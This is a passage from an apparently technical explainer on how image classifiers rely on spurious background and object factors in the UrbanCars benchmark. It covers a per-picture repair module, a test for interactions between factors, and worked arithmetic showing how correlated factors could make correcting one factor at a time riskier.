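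This affects how to repair a network. The researchers trained an extra module to replace the values at the factor's location before lock-in, choosing the layer separately for each picture. Worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, averaged over the two kinds of network, rose from 47.7% to 77.3%, while average accuracy stayed almost the same. Using the single best layer for all pictures gave 73.9%. The module normally treats one specified factor at a time, so someone must first find the factor and mark its location.

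Lock-in is compatible with the additive rule. The rule concerns the total effect of each factor on the output, and two effects can add up there even if both have spread through the same layers. But when they share layers, one factor could also change how the network responds to the other. Let $\Delta$ be the fall in the logit when someone removes a factor. A direct test for such an interaction is

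$$\Delta_{\text{both}} - \Delta_{\text{background}} - \Delta_{\text{object}},$$

which is zero if the effects are purely additive. UrbanCars makes this test possible because researchers can change the background, the object or both while leaving the car untouched.

### Factors that are correlated with each other

Alavi's theory assumes that the factors are independent once the label is known. UrbanCars satisfies this assumption by design, but natural photographs often violate it. For example, fishermen tend to stand by water. The tests described here don't show whether the additive rule still works when two factors tend to appear together.

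The theory's own arithmetic shows what could change. Suppose that a background and an object each match the label 95% of the time but also tend to match together. Both match in 93% of pictures, neither matches in 3%, and only one matches in the remaining 4%, split equally between the two. When both support a label, their combined strength is

$$\log \frac{0.93}{0.03} \approx 3.43,$$

compared with 5.89 if they were independent. Much of what the object reveals about the label is already clear from the background. The best classifier would give each factor a strength of about 1.72 instead of 2.94.

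If developers randomise the object in the training pictures, the background becomes the only spurious evidence, and its strength rises from 1.72 to 2.94. The network actually relies more on the background after this treatment, which never happens with independent factors in Alavi's logistic model. With a core strength of 2.59, the treatment would lower the margin of a picture with only the background reversed from +2.59 to −0.36. Treating one factor at a time could therefore be riskier in natural photographs than the results with independent factors suggest.

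Researchers can test this by editing pictures to create uncommon combinations of factors, but an edit may change more than intended. When Alavi used an automatic image editor on UrbanCars, the background edits often removed or replaced the second object as well. After a classifier was trained on the edited pictures, an uncommon object lowered its accuracy by 2.8 points instead of 10.1, but an uncommon background lowered it by 12.1 points instead of 8.3.
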